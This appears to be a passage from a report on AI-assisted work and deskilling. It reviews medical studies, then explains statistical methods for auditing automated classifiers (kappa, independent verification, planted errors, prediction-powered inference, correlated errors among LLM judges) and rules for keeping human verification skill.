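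The main follow-up from 2026 is a Norwegian trial that tested doctors before, during and after a period with AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors. Seven were relatively inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

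| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a final rate of about 23 to 31 percent. This excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish study's main estimate, but not a smaller one.

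Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the Japanese result, because the Japanese doctors were also still using AI. The studies also used different measures. The Norwegian trial didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a loss of skill that affected only small polyps. Its experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

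*Augmentation or erosion*, published in October 2026, rates the Polish result as only a "signal", its label for findings from a single study or from designs open to other explanations. Its search found no other direct study of the question, although the Japanese and Norwegian studies had already appeared. Together, those two studies make a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists less likely, but a smaller or temporary drop on days without AI remains possible.

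### Two experiments on lung-cancer diagnosis

In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) report two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital that contradicted the expectation that beginners would suffer most because they have no established skill to fall back on. They preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. The participants, second-year master's students in medical sciences with no training in reading scans, had to decide whether nodules on chest scans were cancer.

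In the first experiment, 336 students attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. In half the workshops, the instructor also showed an AI system's outlines and measurements of the nodules and its estimated probabilities of cancer. Each student then diagnosed 30 scans, either with the AI or alone. The scans showed 15 cancers, confirmed by surgery and laboratory tests, and 15 harmless nodules, confirmed by three years without significant change.

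Students who saw the AI only in the workshop got 71 percent right when they later worked alone, compared with 68 percent for students who never saw it. This small gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of cancers they recognised fell by about 5 percentage points, although this drop was only weakly significant. In screening, the additional missed cancers could outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms.

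The second experiment, with 240 other students, tested whether people learn from using the AI. One group had it for the first 15 scans only. Another saw a version in the workshop that gave outlines and probabilities but no measurements. The table covers the last 15 scans, which everyone diagnosed alone. The researchers also simulated groups of three by combining individual students' answers by majority vote.

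| Earlier use of AI | Individual accuracy | Accuracy of groups of three | Group accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 82% | 87% |
| In the workshop | 82% | 86% | 92% |
| On the first 15 scans | 88% | 93% | 96% |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the AI caused the improvement. The ten-point gain from earlier practice is large, and these students also recognised 10 percentage points more of the cancers. The reduced version in the workshop didn't lower the share of cancers students recognised, so the drop in the first experiment may have been due to chance.

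The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans, so its probabilities gave students a fairly reliable check on their own judgement. The control group practised without this check. The larger gain therefore shows that practice with a good AI is better than practice without it, but not that the AI is better than a teacher who corrects each answer. The workshops are a closer comparison with ordinary teaching because an instructor explained the cases in both versions, and the gain there was only 3 or 4 points.

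It is less clear whether students also learned the AI's errors. He et al. conclude that practice with AI made students' mistakes less alike, because group accuracy came closer to what it would have been if members' errors were independent. But that gap also shrinks when people make fewer errors of any kind. Groups that had practised with the AI were wrong 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if their errors had been independent. For the control groups, the figures were 18 and 13 percent. Relative to their error rates, the students who had practised with AI shared their remaining mistakes at least as much as the control groups did.

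The AI's developers had trained it on more than 40,000 cases with laboratory diagnoses, so the patterns beginners could learn from it were mostly real. But beginners who practised with a classifier trained on operator labels would also learn the errors those operators share. A new coder might become more accurate overall and still learn to record water instead of the floor.

### Why the results might differ

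The colonoscopy and lung-cancer results conflict less than they seem to. The Polish endoscopists had built up skill over decades that they could then lose. The Chinese students had almost no experience, so nearly any reliable information could help them. The lung-cancer AI was also clearly better than the students, whereas an experienced endoscopist may learn little from software that marks many trivial growths.

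The two kinds of software also took over different parts of the work. A doctor can respond to a mark on a colonoscopy image without having searched that area, so the software can replace some of the searching. A student who is shown a 70 percent probability that a nodule is cancerous still has to give a diagnosis. He et al. think that the mental effort of making the diagnosis is probably necessary for learning, although their experiments didn't test this. An operator who studies why a suggested injury code fits may learn from it, while one who clicks "accept" probably won't.

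Motivation may have mattered as well. The students had reason to try hard, because they knew they were taking a test and the best performers won money. The endoscopists were doing routine work, where results depend on everyday effort as well as ability. An endoscopist could therefore find fewer adenomas without losing the ability to find them.

Time is another important difference. The Polish study covered about three months of AI use, while the students went straight from 15 scans with the AI to 15 without it. The experiment shows that the students could apply what they had just learned, but not that they would remember it a month later or that years of constant help would benefit them. He and colleagues also compared randomly assigned groups at the same time, whereas Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods, so part of the apparent conflict may come from changes in Poland that had nothing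 to do with AI.

### A randomised experiment with logic puzzles

In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 participants puzzles in which they used clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone for at least eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned groups, then alone again. One group had no help. The other two could ask a simulated AI for help once per puzzle, for a small penalty. The AI revealed the correct position of one object to one group and of three objects to the other.

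Access to help had no clear effect on average performance in the final phase. People who could have had three positions revealed did about as well as those who never had help. Those who could have had only one revealed did somewhat worse, but the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.08).

The amount of help people chose was more closely related to their later results. Wu and colleagues matched 24 people who had asked for help on more than 40 percent of puzzles with people who had started at a similar level and used no help. In the final phase, the heavy users placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 4.99 objects and 78 seconds for the others. People who had asked for help on fewer puzzles did no worse than the people they were matched with.

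This comparison wasn't randomised, so the people who asked for more help may have been tired, bored or slow to learn, and would have done worse anyway. The task also differs considerably from classification. Participants had to reason out an answer, the help was always correct, and they saw the full solution after every puzzle. An operator sees the classifier's whole answer without asking, that answer is sometimes wrong, and the operator seldom sees the correct one afterwards. The experiment is better evidence that people differ in how they use help than that a classifier would damage an operator's skill.

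### Recovery after AI is removed

To show that a lost skill comes back, researchers have to measure the loss and then the recovery in the same people. The Polish study has no period after the doctors stopped using AI. The Norwegian trial has one, but its doctors used AI throughout the middle phase, so it didn't measure their unaided skill during that phase. Their skill may have dipped and recovered, or it may never have changed. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in random order. Such trials would separate the effect of AI from changes over time, and could measure recovery by testing doctors repeatedly after they stop using AI.

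For beginners, merely returning to their original skill level may be a loss. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors might have been expected to improve in the 17 months or so that passed, on average, between their first and final examinations. Their detection rate was somewhat higher by the end, but the increase almost disappears after adjustment for differences between the doctors. The AI may have held them back, or they may already have passed the stage at which doctors improve quickly. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate change.

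None of these studies tested people who had done almost no unaided work for years. The endoscopists still handled the camera and removed growths when the software was on. By contrast, coders lose most of their practice when a classifier assigns 95 percent of the codes in a category, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' classifier did for the nature of the injury in 2022. Experienced coders might recover their skill quickly, because relearning something is often easier than learning it for the first time. People hired after the handover would have to learn the work from the beginning.

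## How to measure quality when operators and machine agree

Even 97 percent agreement between a classifier and its operators can't show that either is right, because the classifier learned from their labels and they may accept its suggestions without checking them.

### Cohen's kappa

Agreement can also be high just because one category is very common. Suppose a moderator and a classifier judge the same 1,000 posts, and each decides that 50 of them break the rules. They agree on 950 posts, or 95 percent. But with 50 disagreements, they flagged only 25 of the same posts, so the moderator would have left up half of the posts the classifier removed.

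Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both parties assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. They would then both leave up 0.95 × 0.95 of the posts and both remove 0.05 × 0.05, so pₑ is 0.905. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

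Real studies contain more extreme cases. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with one another 92.6 percent of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067 because they marked nearly everything as correct. A language model agreed with the experts 95.7 percent of the time, and the paper concludes that its annotations are comparable in quality to theirs. But the experts' agreement rate and kappa imply that they answered "correct" about 96 percent of the time, so a program that always answered "correct" would have agreed with them about as often as the model did.

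A weakness of kappa is that it depends on the mix of cases. Suppose two operators each correctly judge 95 percent of the posts that break the rules and 95 percent of those that don't, and make their errors independently. They agree on 90.5 percent of posts whatever the mix. If half of the posts break the rules, their kappa is 0.81, but if 5 percent do, it is 0.45. A handover changes the mix of cases that operators see, so it can change their kappa even if they work just as well as before. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes the objection that kappa treats agreement on a common category as luck even when it comes from expertise.

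For this reason, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend a statistic called AC1, which assumes that less agreement arises by chance than kappa does. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 84 percent, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The low kappa, which Zec and colleagues consider misleading, is arguably the more informative figure, because the evaluators agreed about the ordinary trials but hardly at all about which ones had randomised communities. One evaluator found no community trials, another found four and the third found six, and the published figures imply that the second and third had only one in common.

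Publishing the counts for each category alongside any single statistic is safer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) also reports how much more or less often an automated labeller uses a label than people do, because kappa alone can't distinguish a labeller that overuses the label from one that underuses it.

None of these statistics shows whether an agreed label is correct. If the operators and the classifier both record "water" for every accident on a wet floor, kappa counts this as excellent agreement. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement that arises because one party learned from the other. Even when a model did not learn from the people it is compared with, kappa does not show who is right. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled the errors in AI agents' work, with a kappa of 0.47 between them. The language model GPT-5.6-sol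 had an average kappa of 0.54 with the two people, agreeing with the first on 84.5 percent of labels and with the second on 91.5 percent. The model may have been more accurate than either person, or it may have shared the second person's habits.

### Dependent and independent verification

Statistical offices faced this problem decades before they used AI, because they employed clerks to check the codes of other clerks. Studies at the US National Center for Health Statistics, which codes causes of death, and at the Census Bureau found that checkers who could see the first coder's answer were biased towards it. Harris reports in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* that these dependent verifiers accepted up to 70 percent of wrong codes, though they almost never changed a right code to a wrong one.

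Statistics Sweden assumed as a rule of thumb that dependent verifiers would leave half of all wrong codes unchanged. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, describes a test of this on Sweden's 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders classified a sample of the forms separately, and the code that most of them chose counted as correct. An expert decided when all three differed. The results for one part of the sample were:

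| Item | Wrong before checking | Wrong after checking | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to head of household | 19 of 1,147 | 9 | 53% |
| Industry | 80 of 548 | 53 | 34% |

Harris reports the same pattern, with dependent verification working better for simple items such as sex and age than for medical conditions. This is probably because a wrong code for a simple item plainly contradicts the form. With a three-digit industry code, several answers may look plausible, so the checker has to work out the right one to know that the recorded one is wrong. Anchoring makes it tempting to skip that work. Lyberg cautions that the Swedish figures probably overstate how badly dependent checking performed, because some of the "errors" matched the code chosen by one of the three skilled coders.

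Lyberg also concludes that the more accurate coders should work first and the less accurate ones should check them, which reverses the usual arrangement. Suppose one group gets 10 percent of codes wrong, another gets 20 percent wrong, and either group finds half of the errors when checking. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group checks, 10 percent of the final codes are wrong. If they swap roles, only 5 percent are. By the same reasoning, an accurate classifier should code first and operators should check it. This may be a good way to produce codes, but it is a poor way to measure the classifier's accuracy, because operators correct only the errors they notice.

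The National Center for Health Statistics measured coding quality through independent verification. One coder handled a whole batch of records, and two others coded a sample of it without seeing the first coder's answers. The code chosen by at least two of the three counted as correct. If the first coder's error rate was too high, the Center had the entire batch coded again.

A study of cause-of-death coding tested how reliable these majority codes were. All three coders agreed on 90.3 percent of codes, and 98.5 percent of those codes were right. When only two agreed, their code was right slightly less than 80 percent of the time. Overall, the majority code was right about 97 percent of the time. The third coder seldom changed the result, so in 1982 the Center began using two coders and calling in a third only when the first two disagreed. Together with smaller samples, this cut the cost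 of measuring quality by 75 percent.

Independent coders can still make the same mistake. In Lyberg's example from cause-of-death coding, the instructions assign code 111 to a certain diagnosis, but a later instruction changes it to 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Two coders who stop reading at the first instruction will outvote a more careful colleague. Lyberg also cites tests of occupation coding in which an expert judged the agreed code to be wrong in 0.7 to 1.8 percent of cases.

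A classifier used as one of the two independent coders to save money could repeat its operators' mistakes. If most of the operators whose labels trained it had stopped at the first instruction, it would also assign 111. Its code would then match a careless operator's, and the case would never reach a third person.

### A working audit

A modern version of independent verification can measure the classifier's errors on the cases it decides alone:

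1. Draw a random sample of these cases, for example once a month. Rare or important codes can have a larger share of the sample, as long as the organisation records each case's chance of selection.
2. Have two people code each case separately from the original report, without seeing the classifier's code or each other's.
3. Send their disagreements to a third person, who doesn't see the classifier's code either. Include a few cases on which the first two agreed, to find out how often they were both wrong.
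4. Only then compare the classifier's codes with the settled ones.
5. Weight the results so that they represent all the cases the classifier decided.

The weighting matters whenever some codes have a larger share of the sample than of the work. Suppose a classifier decides 100,000 cases, and the auditors check 300 with common codes and 300 with rare ones:

| Classifier's code | Cases decided | Cases audited | Found wrong | Estimated errors |
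|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90,000 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 900 |
| Rare | 10,000 | 300 | 30 (10%) | 1,000 |

The auditors found 33 errors in 600 cases, or 5.5 percent. But the estimated total is 1,900 errors in 100,000 cases, so the classifier's error rate is about 1.9 percent.

The sample size depends on the question, but a few hundred cases may be enough to show that errors are rare. If the error rate were 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 cases without an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An audit that finds no errors in 300 cases therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 percent. In general, if an audit finds no errors in n cases, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

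Estimating a rate precisely takes far more work. The number of cases needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected error rate and m is the acceptable margin. For an error rate of 2 percent and a margin of half a percentage point, this is 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or about 3,000 cases. At two minutes each, two auditors would need 200 hours in total, before anyone settled their disagreements. Halving the margin again would take 12,000 cases.

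A good overall result is also weak evidence of accuracy on rare codes. If a code makes up 1 percent of cases, a simple random sample of 300 will contain about three cases with that code. The classifier could get a third of all cases with that code wrong without the audit finding a single one of those errors.

Organisations that publish only totals still need to know how many individual cases are wrong. If a classifier codes 500 slips as trips and 500 trips as slips, both totals are right, but a study of slips based on those records will include 500 trips and miss 500 slips. Such errors also distort comparisons over time. Lyberg cites an early study of Sweden's labour force survey in which only 40 percent of the apparent moves between broad occupational groups were real, and the rest came from coding errors.

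### When the auditors make mistakes

These calculations assume that the auditors are always right. If they notice only half of the classifier's errors, a sample of 300 in which they find none shows only that the error rate is below about 2 percent, and a measured rate of 2 percent means a true rate of about 4 percent.

Harris shows how missed errors affect a rule for accepting batches of work. Checkers examine 90 codes from a batch and accept the batch if they find seven or fewer errors. If 14 percent of the codes in the batch are wrong, checkers who find every error accept it 5.3 percent of the time, while those who miss half of the errors accept it 70.6 percent of the time.

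Auditors can also mistake right codes for wrong ones. If e is the classifier's true error rate, d the share of its errors that auditors detect, and f the share of its correct codes that they wrongly reject, then

measured error rate = d × e + f × (1 − e)

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1 percent of cases, and the auditors detect 80 percent of its errors but reject 2 percent of its correct codes. The measured error rate is 2.8 percent, mostly from the auditors' own mistakes. An organisation that knows the auditors' detection and false rejection rates can calculate the true error rate, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both in its estimates when the checker is an AI model. But the result is very sensitive to the false rejection rate. If the organisation believed that auditors rejected 1 percent of correct codes instead of 2, it would calculate an error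 rate of about 2.3 percent instead of 1.

A very accurate classifier can therefore be better than the standard used to judge it. The majority codes in the cause-of-death study were right about 97 percent of the time. A perfect classifier would disagree with such codes in about 3 percent of cases, and a classifier that had learned the coders' shared errors would score higher. Checking ten times as many cases against the same codes would make the score more precise but would not correct this bias.

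In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked reference answers in two test sets for translating English sentences into formal logic. About 42 percent of the answers they checked in each set were wrong. After they corrected one set, the measured accuracy of three language models rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, and the best model gained the most.

A common shortcut is to re-examine only the cases where the auditors disagree with the classifier. This corrects some errors wrongly attributed to the classifier but misses every error it shares with the auditors, so it overstates the classifier's accuracy. This is another reason to give the third person some of the cases on which the first two agreed.

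### Planted cases

An organisation can estimate how many errors its checkers miss by planting errors for them to find. Airports do this because security officers so rarely see a real weapon. A system called threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that regulations in many countries require it and that airports also use it to identify officers who miss too many threats. Statistical offices have used "master sets" of cases with known codes in a similar way. According to Lyberg, such a set can show whether a coder is ready for real work or an experienced coder's performance is getting worse.

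For a classifier, the organisation would plant wrong suggestions among those that operators review. Suppose operators catch 60 of 100 planted errors and, in the same period, correct 30 of the classifier's own errors. If they catch both kinds at the same rate, the classifier made 30 / 0.6 = 50 errors, and 20 remain in the records.

This estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82 percent of simple slips but only 31 percent of figures that broke a definition. If the real errors were as easy to catch as the slips, 30 corrections would imply about 37 errors in all. If they were as hard to catch as the broken definitions, there would be about 97. Random wrong codes are easy to plant but also easy to notice, so errors from earlier audits are a better source. Airports have a similar problem because some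 of the projected images look unrealistic.

Planting errors also makes errors more common. When targets are rare, people miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Planted errors may therefore make operators more alert but also more likely to reject correct codes. The detection rate measured during the exercise may not last after it ends.

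The results also need to reach someone who can use them. In 2016 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that some airports had not submitted their threat image results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. This limited the Transportation Security Administration's ability to use the results to improve training. A coding office also has to remove planted codes from its records before anyone publishes those records or trains a model on them.

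### Sampling the discarded pile

Planted cases test only the people who see them, and nobody checks most of what a classifier rejects. Lawyers face this problem in large lawsuits, where software may sort a huge collection of documents into those that look relevant and those that nobody will read. Lawyers can check a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many are relevant. Sampling is an established part of this work, and guides to it include Consilio's *Sampling Techniques for Litigation and Investigations* (2022).

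Suppose the software selects 10,000 of 100,000 documents, and lawyers find that 8,000 are relevant. They then read a random 1,500 of the 90,000 discarded documents and find 30 relevant ones. That is 2 percent, which suggests that about 1,800 of the discarded documents are relevant. The software has therefore found about 8,000 of 9,800 relevant documents, or 82 percent. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 77 and 87 percent.

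A moderation team could do the same with posts that its classifier left up, which appeals against removals never cover. The main difficulty is the size of the pile. Even if a sample of 300 discarded documents contained nothing relevant, up to 1 percent of the pile, or 900 documents, could still be relevant. A sample can show roughly how much the classifier misses, but it is unlikely to contain the one email that would decide a case. Finding that email requires a targeted search.

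### Combining a small audit with the machine's labels

An audited sample can also correct the totals that an organisation calculates from its classifier's labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that starts with the machine's average over a large set of cases and subtracts its average error in the audited sample:

Estimate = (1/N) Σ f(unaudited case) − (1/n) Σ [f(audited case) − y]

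N is the number of unaudited cases, n is the number of audited cases, f is the machine's label and y is the auditors' label. For an estimate of the share of accidents that were slips, each label is 1 for a slip and 0 for anything else.

Suppose the classifier records a slip in 30 percent of 100,000 reports. In a random sample of 1,000 further reports, it records 310 slips and the auditors record 280. The classifier's figure is therefore 3 percentage points too high, and the estimate is 27 percent. The 95 percent margin is

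±1.96 × √(σ²₍f−y₎/n + σ²₍f₎/N)

where the first variance describes how much the machine's errors vary between cases and the second how much its labels vary. If the 1,000 reports include 40 that only the classifier called slips and 10 that only the auditors did, the margin is 1.4 points. The audited sample alone would give an estimate of 28 percent with a margin of 2.8 points. To get the smaller margin without the classifier's labels, the auditors would have to code about 3,900 reports.

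The method builds on older techniques from survey sampling. Its basic form requires that the audited and unaudited cases come from the same population and that the classifier was not trained on the audited ones. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but poor labels can make the margin of error wider than it would be using the audited sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight that reduces the influence of the machine's labels when they are unhelpful.

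Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared machine translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* and showed that, when machine scores are plentiful, the share of human judgements saved is about the square of the correlation between human and machine scores. Strictly, the correlation is between the differences in score that humans and the machine give to two systems. A correlation of 0.9 saves about 81 percent of human judgements, while one of 0.5 saves only about 25 percent.

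This method corrects a total without identifying which reports are wrong. It is less useful for measuring the classifier's error rate, because that requires a predictor of where the errors are. The classifier's confidence might help, but if its correlation with actual errors were 0.3, it would shrink the audit by only about 9 percent. A second model might predict the errors better.

### A second AI model as the checker

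Today's language models could check every case at low cost, and many are very accurate. Their usefulness as a check depends on whether they make different mistakes from the classifier.

Studies of language models suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected from random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. It also marked down models that were better than itself.

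Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that choose the better of two responses. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges based on smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

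Suppose a classifier and a checker with errors this similar each get 80 of 1,000 two-category cases wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 6 cases, and the checker would catch 74 of the classifier's 80 errors. Instead, they are both wrong 7.7 times as often, on about 49 cases, and the checker catches only 31 errors.

Choosing a different type of model may help less than hoped. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But on the same test, a majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was more accurate than a vote of the whole mixed panel (93.3 percent against 91.5). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. The paper can't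 determine why, but the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings of incomplete instructions.

A checker can still be very useful for deciding which cases people should review first. Brunello and colleagues used a language model to flag doubtful logic formulas and propose replacements. Accuracy could then reach 90 percent after people had reviewed fewer than 20 percent of the cases, whereas unguided review would have required more than 76 percent. Much of the gain must have come from the model's replacements, since people who review a fifth of the cases can correct at most a fifth of them. In one set, the model wrongly flagged only about 3 percent of correct formulas, so reviewers wasted little time on false alarms.

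Auditors need to sample both flagged and unflagged cases to estimate the overall error rate, because the flagged cases are not a random sample. Suppose a checker disagrees with the classifier on 5,000 of 100,000 cases. Auditors examine 500 of these and find the classifier wrong on 300, which implies about 3,000 errors. They also examine 1,500 of the other 95,000 cases and find 15 errors, which implies about 950 more. If they had sampled only the disagreements, they would have missed these 950 errors, which the checker also made and which are almost a quarter of the classifier's total.

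## How much human skill to keep, and how

A second AI model tends to miss the errors it shares with the classifier, so an organisation still needs people who can find errors without a machine. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, call this ability verification capacity and define it separately for each specified kind of error. A coder who spots every wrong body-part code may still miss an event code that breaks a codebook rule.

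Verification capacity behaves like a stock. Some of it disappears each period as people lose practice or leave, and practice and training add to it, often after a delay:

Next period's capacity = q × this period's capacity + newly effective practice and training

Here q is the share that survives. If 10 percent disappears each period, an organisation with a stock of 100 has to add 10 each period to stay level. If it adds only 5, the stock falls towards 50. Gan and Gan cite research showing that people who stop practising lose mental and accuracy-based skills, which classification work relies on, faster than physical ones.

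### How human skill and a machine combine

Gan and Gan measure capacity with signal detection theory. Imagine that an operator gives every code a private score for how suspicious it looks. Wrong codes get higher scores on average, but the scores of right and wrong codes overlap. The operator rejects all codes above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more wrong codes but also rejects more right ones, which are false alarms. The distance between the two average scores, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"), and a test can estimate it:

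d′ = z(share of wrong codes caught) − z(share of right codes rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent and −1.645 for 5 percent, so an operator who catches half of the errors and rejects 5 percent of the correct codes has a d′ of 1.645.

The model also includes an automated checker, such as software that flags suspect codes for operators. If the operators and the checker provide independent evidence, their squared values add up:

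d′² of the team = d′² of people without the training + skill + d′² of the checker

In Gan and Gan's illustration, people without task-specific training have a d′² of 0.25. With false alarms fixed at 5 percent, the formula gives these detection rates:

| Help available | Errors caught with a skill of 1 | Errors caught with a skill of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 30% | 44% |
| Weak checker (d′² of 2.25) | 59% | 68% |
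| Strong checker (d′² of 16) | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The extra unit of skill catches 14 more errors in every hundred when there is no checker, but almost none when there is a strong one. An organisation that weighs the cost of training against the errors it prevents will therefore buy less training when it has a strong checker.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

In the illustration, an organisation knows that the checker will sometimes fail. Each period, it chooses how much practice and training to provide, aiming to minimise the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, with outages lasting about eight periods on average, and staff lose 15 percent of their skill per period. The table shows the results after the checker has worked for a long time without failing.

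| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model with invented parameters, not from measurements of real staff. They show that the effect is possible, but not how large it would be in a coding office.

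The strong checker is still worth having. Over the long run, an organisation with it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent with the weak checker. But during interruptions it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent. An organisation that can't accept this could set a minimum level of human skill, such as enough to catch half of the errors unaided. In the illustration, that would raise costs with the strong checker by about 15 percent, but the total would still be less than half of the cost with the weak one.

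An organisation keeps less skill when it doesn't bear all the harm from its mistakes. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent.

The result depends on people and the checker being substitutes. If only an expert can interpret what the software flags, a better tool can make expertise more valuable. The independence assumption is also doubtful for a classifier that learned from its operators, because it shares their errors. The model covers only failures that somebody notices. Staff start retraining as soon as a checker breaks, but a classifier that has drifted keeps producing plausible codes, so the recovery in the last column might not begin for months.

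### Why retraining after a failure comes too late

Suppose an organisation needs a capacity of 1 to meet its detection target, loses 10 percent of its capacity each period, and has no training under way when the classifier fails. Training that starts now first counts four periods later. Existing staff therefore have to cover the current period and the next three. If they start at 1, their capacity falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729, and they miss the target from the second period on. To have 1 left after three rounds of losses, they must start with

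1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

In general, the starting stock has to be the required capacity divided by q^(L − 1), where L is the number of periods before training counts. If L is 8, the starting stock would be 2.09.

Training already under way reduces the reserve needed. If it adds 0.1 each period, a starting stock of 1 is enough, because the gains match the losses. The calculation leaves out any skill that manual work during the failure may rebuild.

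### Accepting more false alarms

An organisation can also catch more errors by asking staff to question more codes. In the illustration with the strong checker, staff have a d′ of about 0.86 when the checker fails. With 5 percent false alarms, they question only codes that score more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average right code. The average wrong code scores well below that cut-off, so they catch only 21.5 percent of errors. Allowing 20 percent false alarms lowers the cut-off to 0.84, just below the average wrong code, and they catch 50.6 percent.

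This creates a lot of extra work. If 30 of 1,000 codes are wrong, staff catch about 15 errors instead of 6, but they question 194 correct codes instead of 49. This makes sense as a temporary measure if someone else reviews the questioned codes. If each rejection changed the record, the harm from the extra false alarms would outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

### Practice rules in nuclear power and aviation

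Some regulators already require a minimum amount of practice. To keep an active licence, an operator at a US nuclear power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, according to *Conditions of licenses* in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Operators must also pass an annual operating test and practise certain emergencies every year, including loss of coolant, according to FindLaw's text of the rule. They can use a simulator for events that do not occur at the plant.

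eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days, in the air or in an approved simulator. A pilot who hasn't must make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The rule doesn't specify how much of the flying the pilot must do by hand.

In 2013 the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, reported that the FAA had no way to determine how often they did. Officials estimated that automation was in use 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this. Of nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used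 autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. The report also cites a study of 30 experienced pilots, 80 percent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on manual manoeuvres were still below the FAA's standard. An organisation therefore needs to record practice and test skill, since staff may overestimate both.

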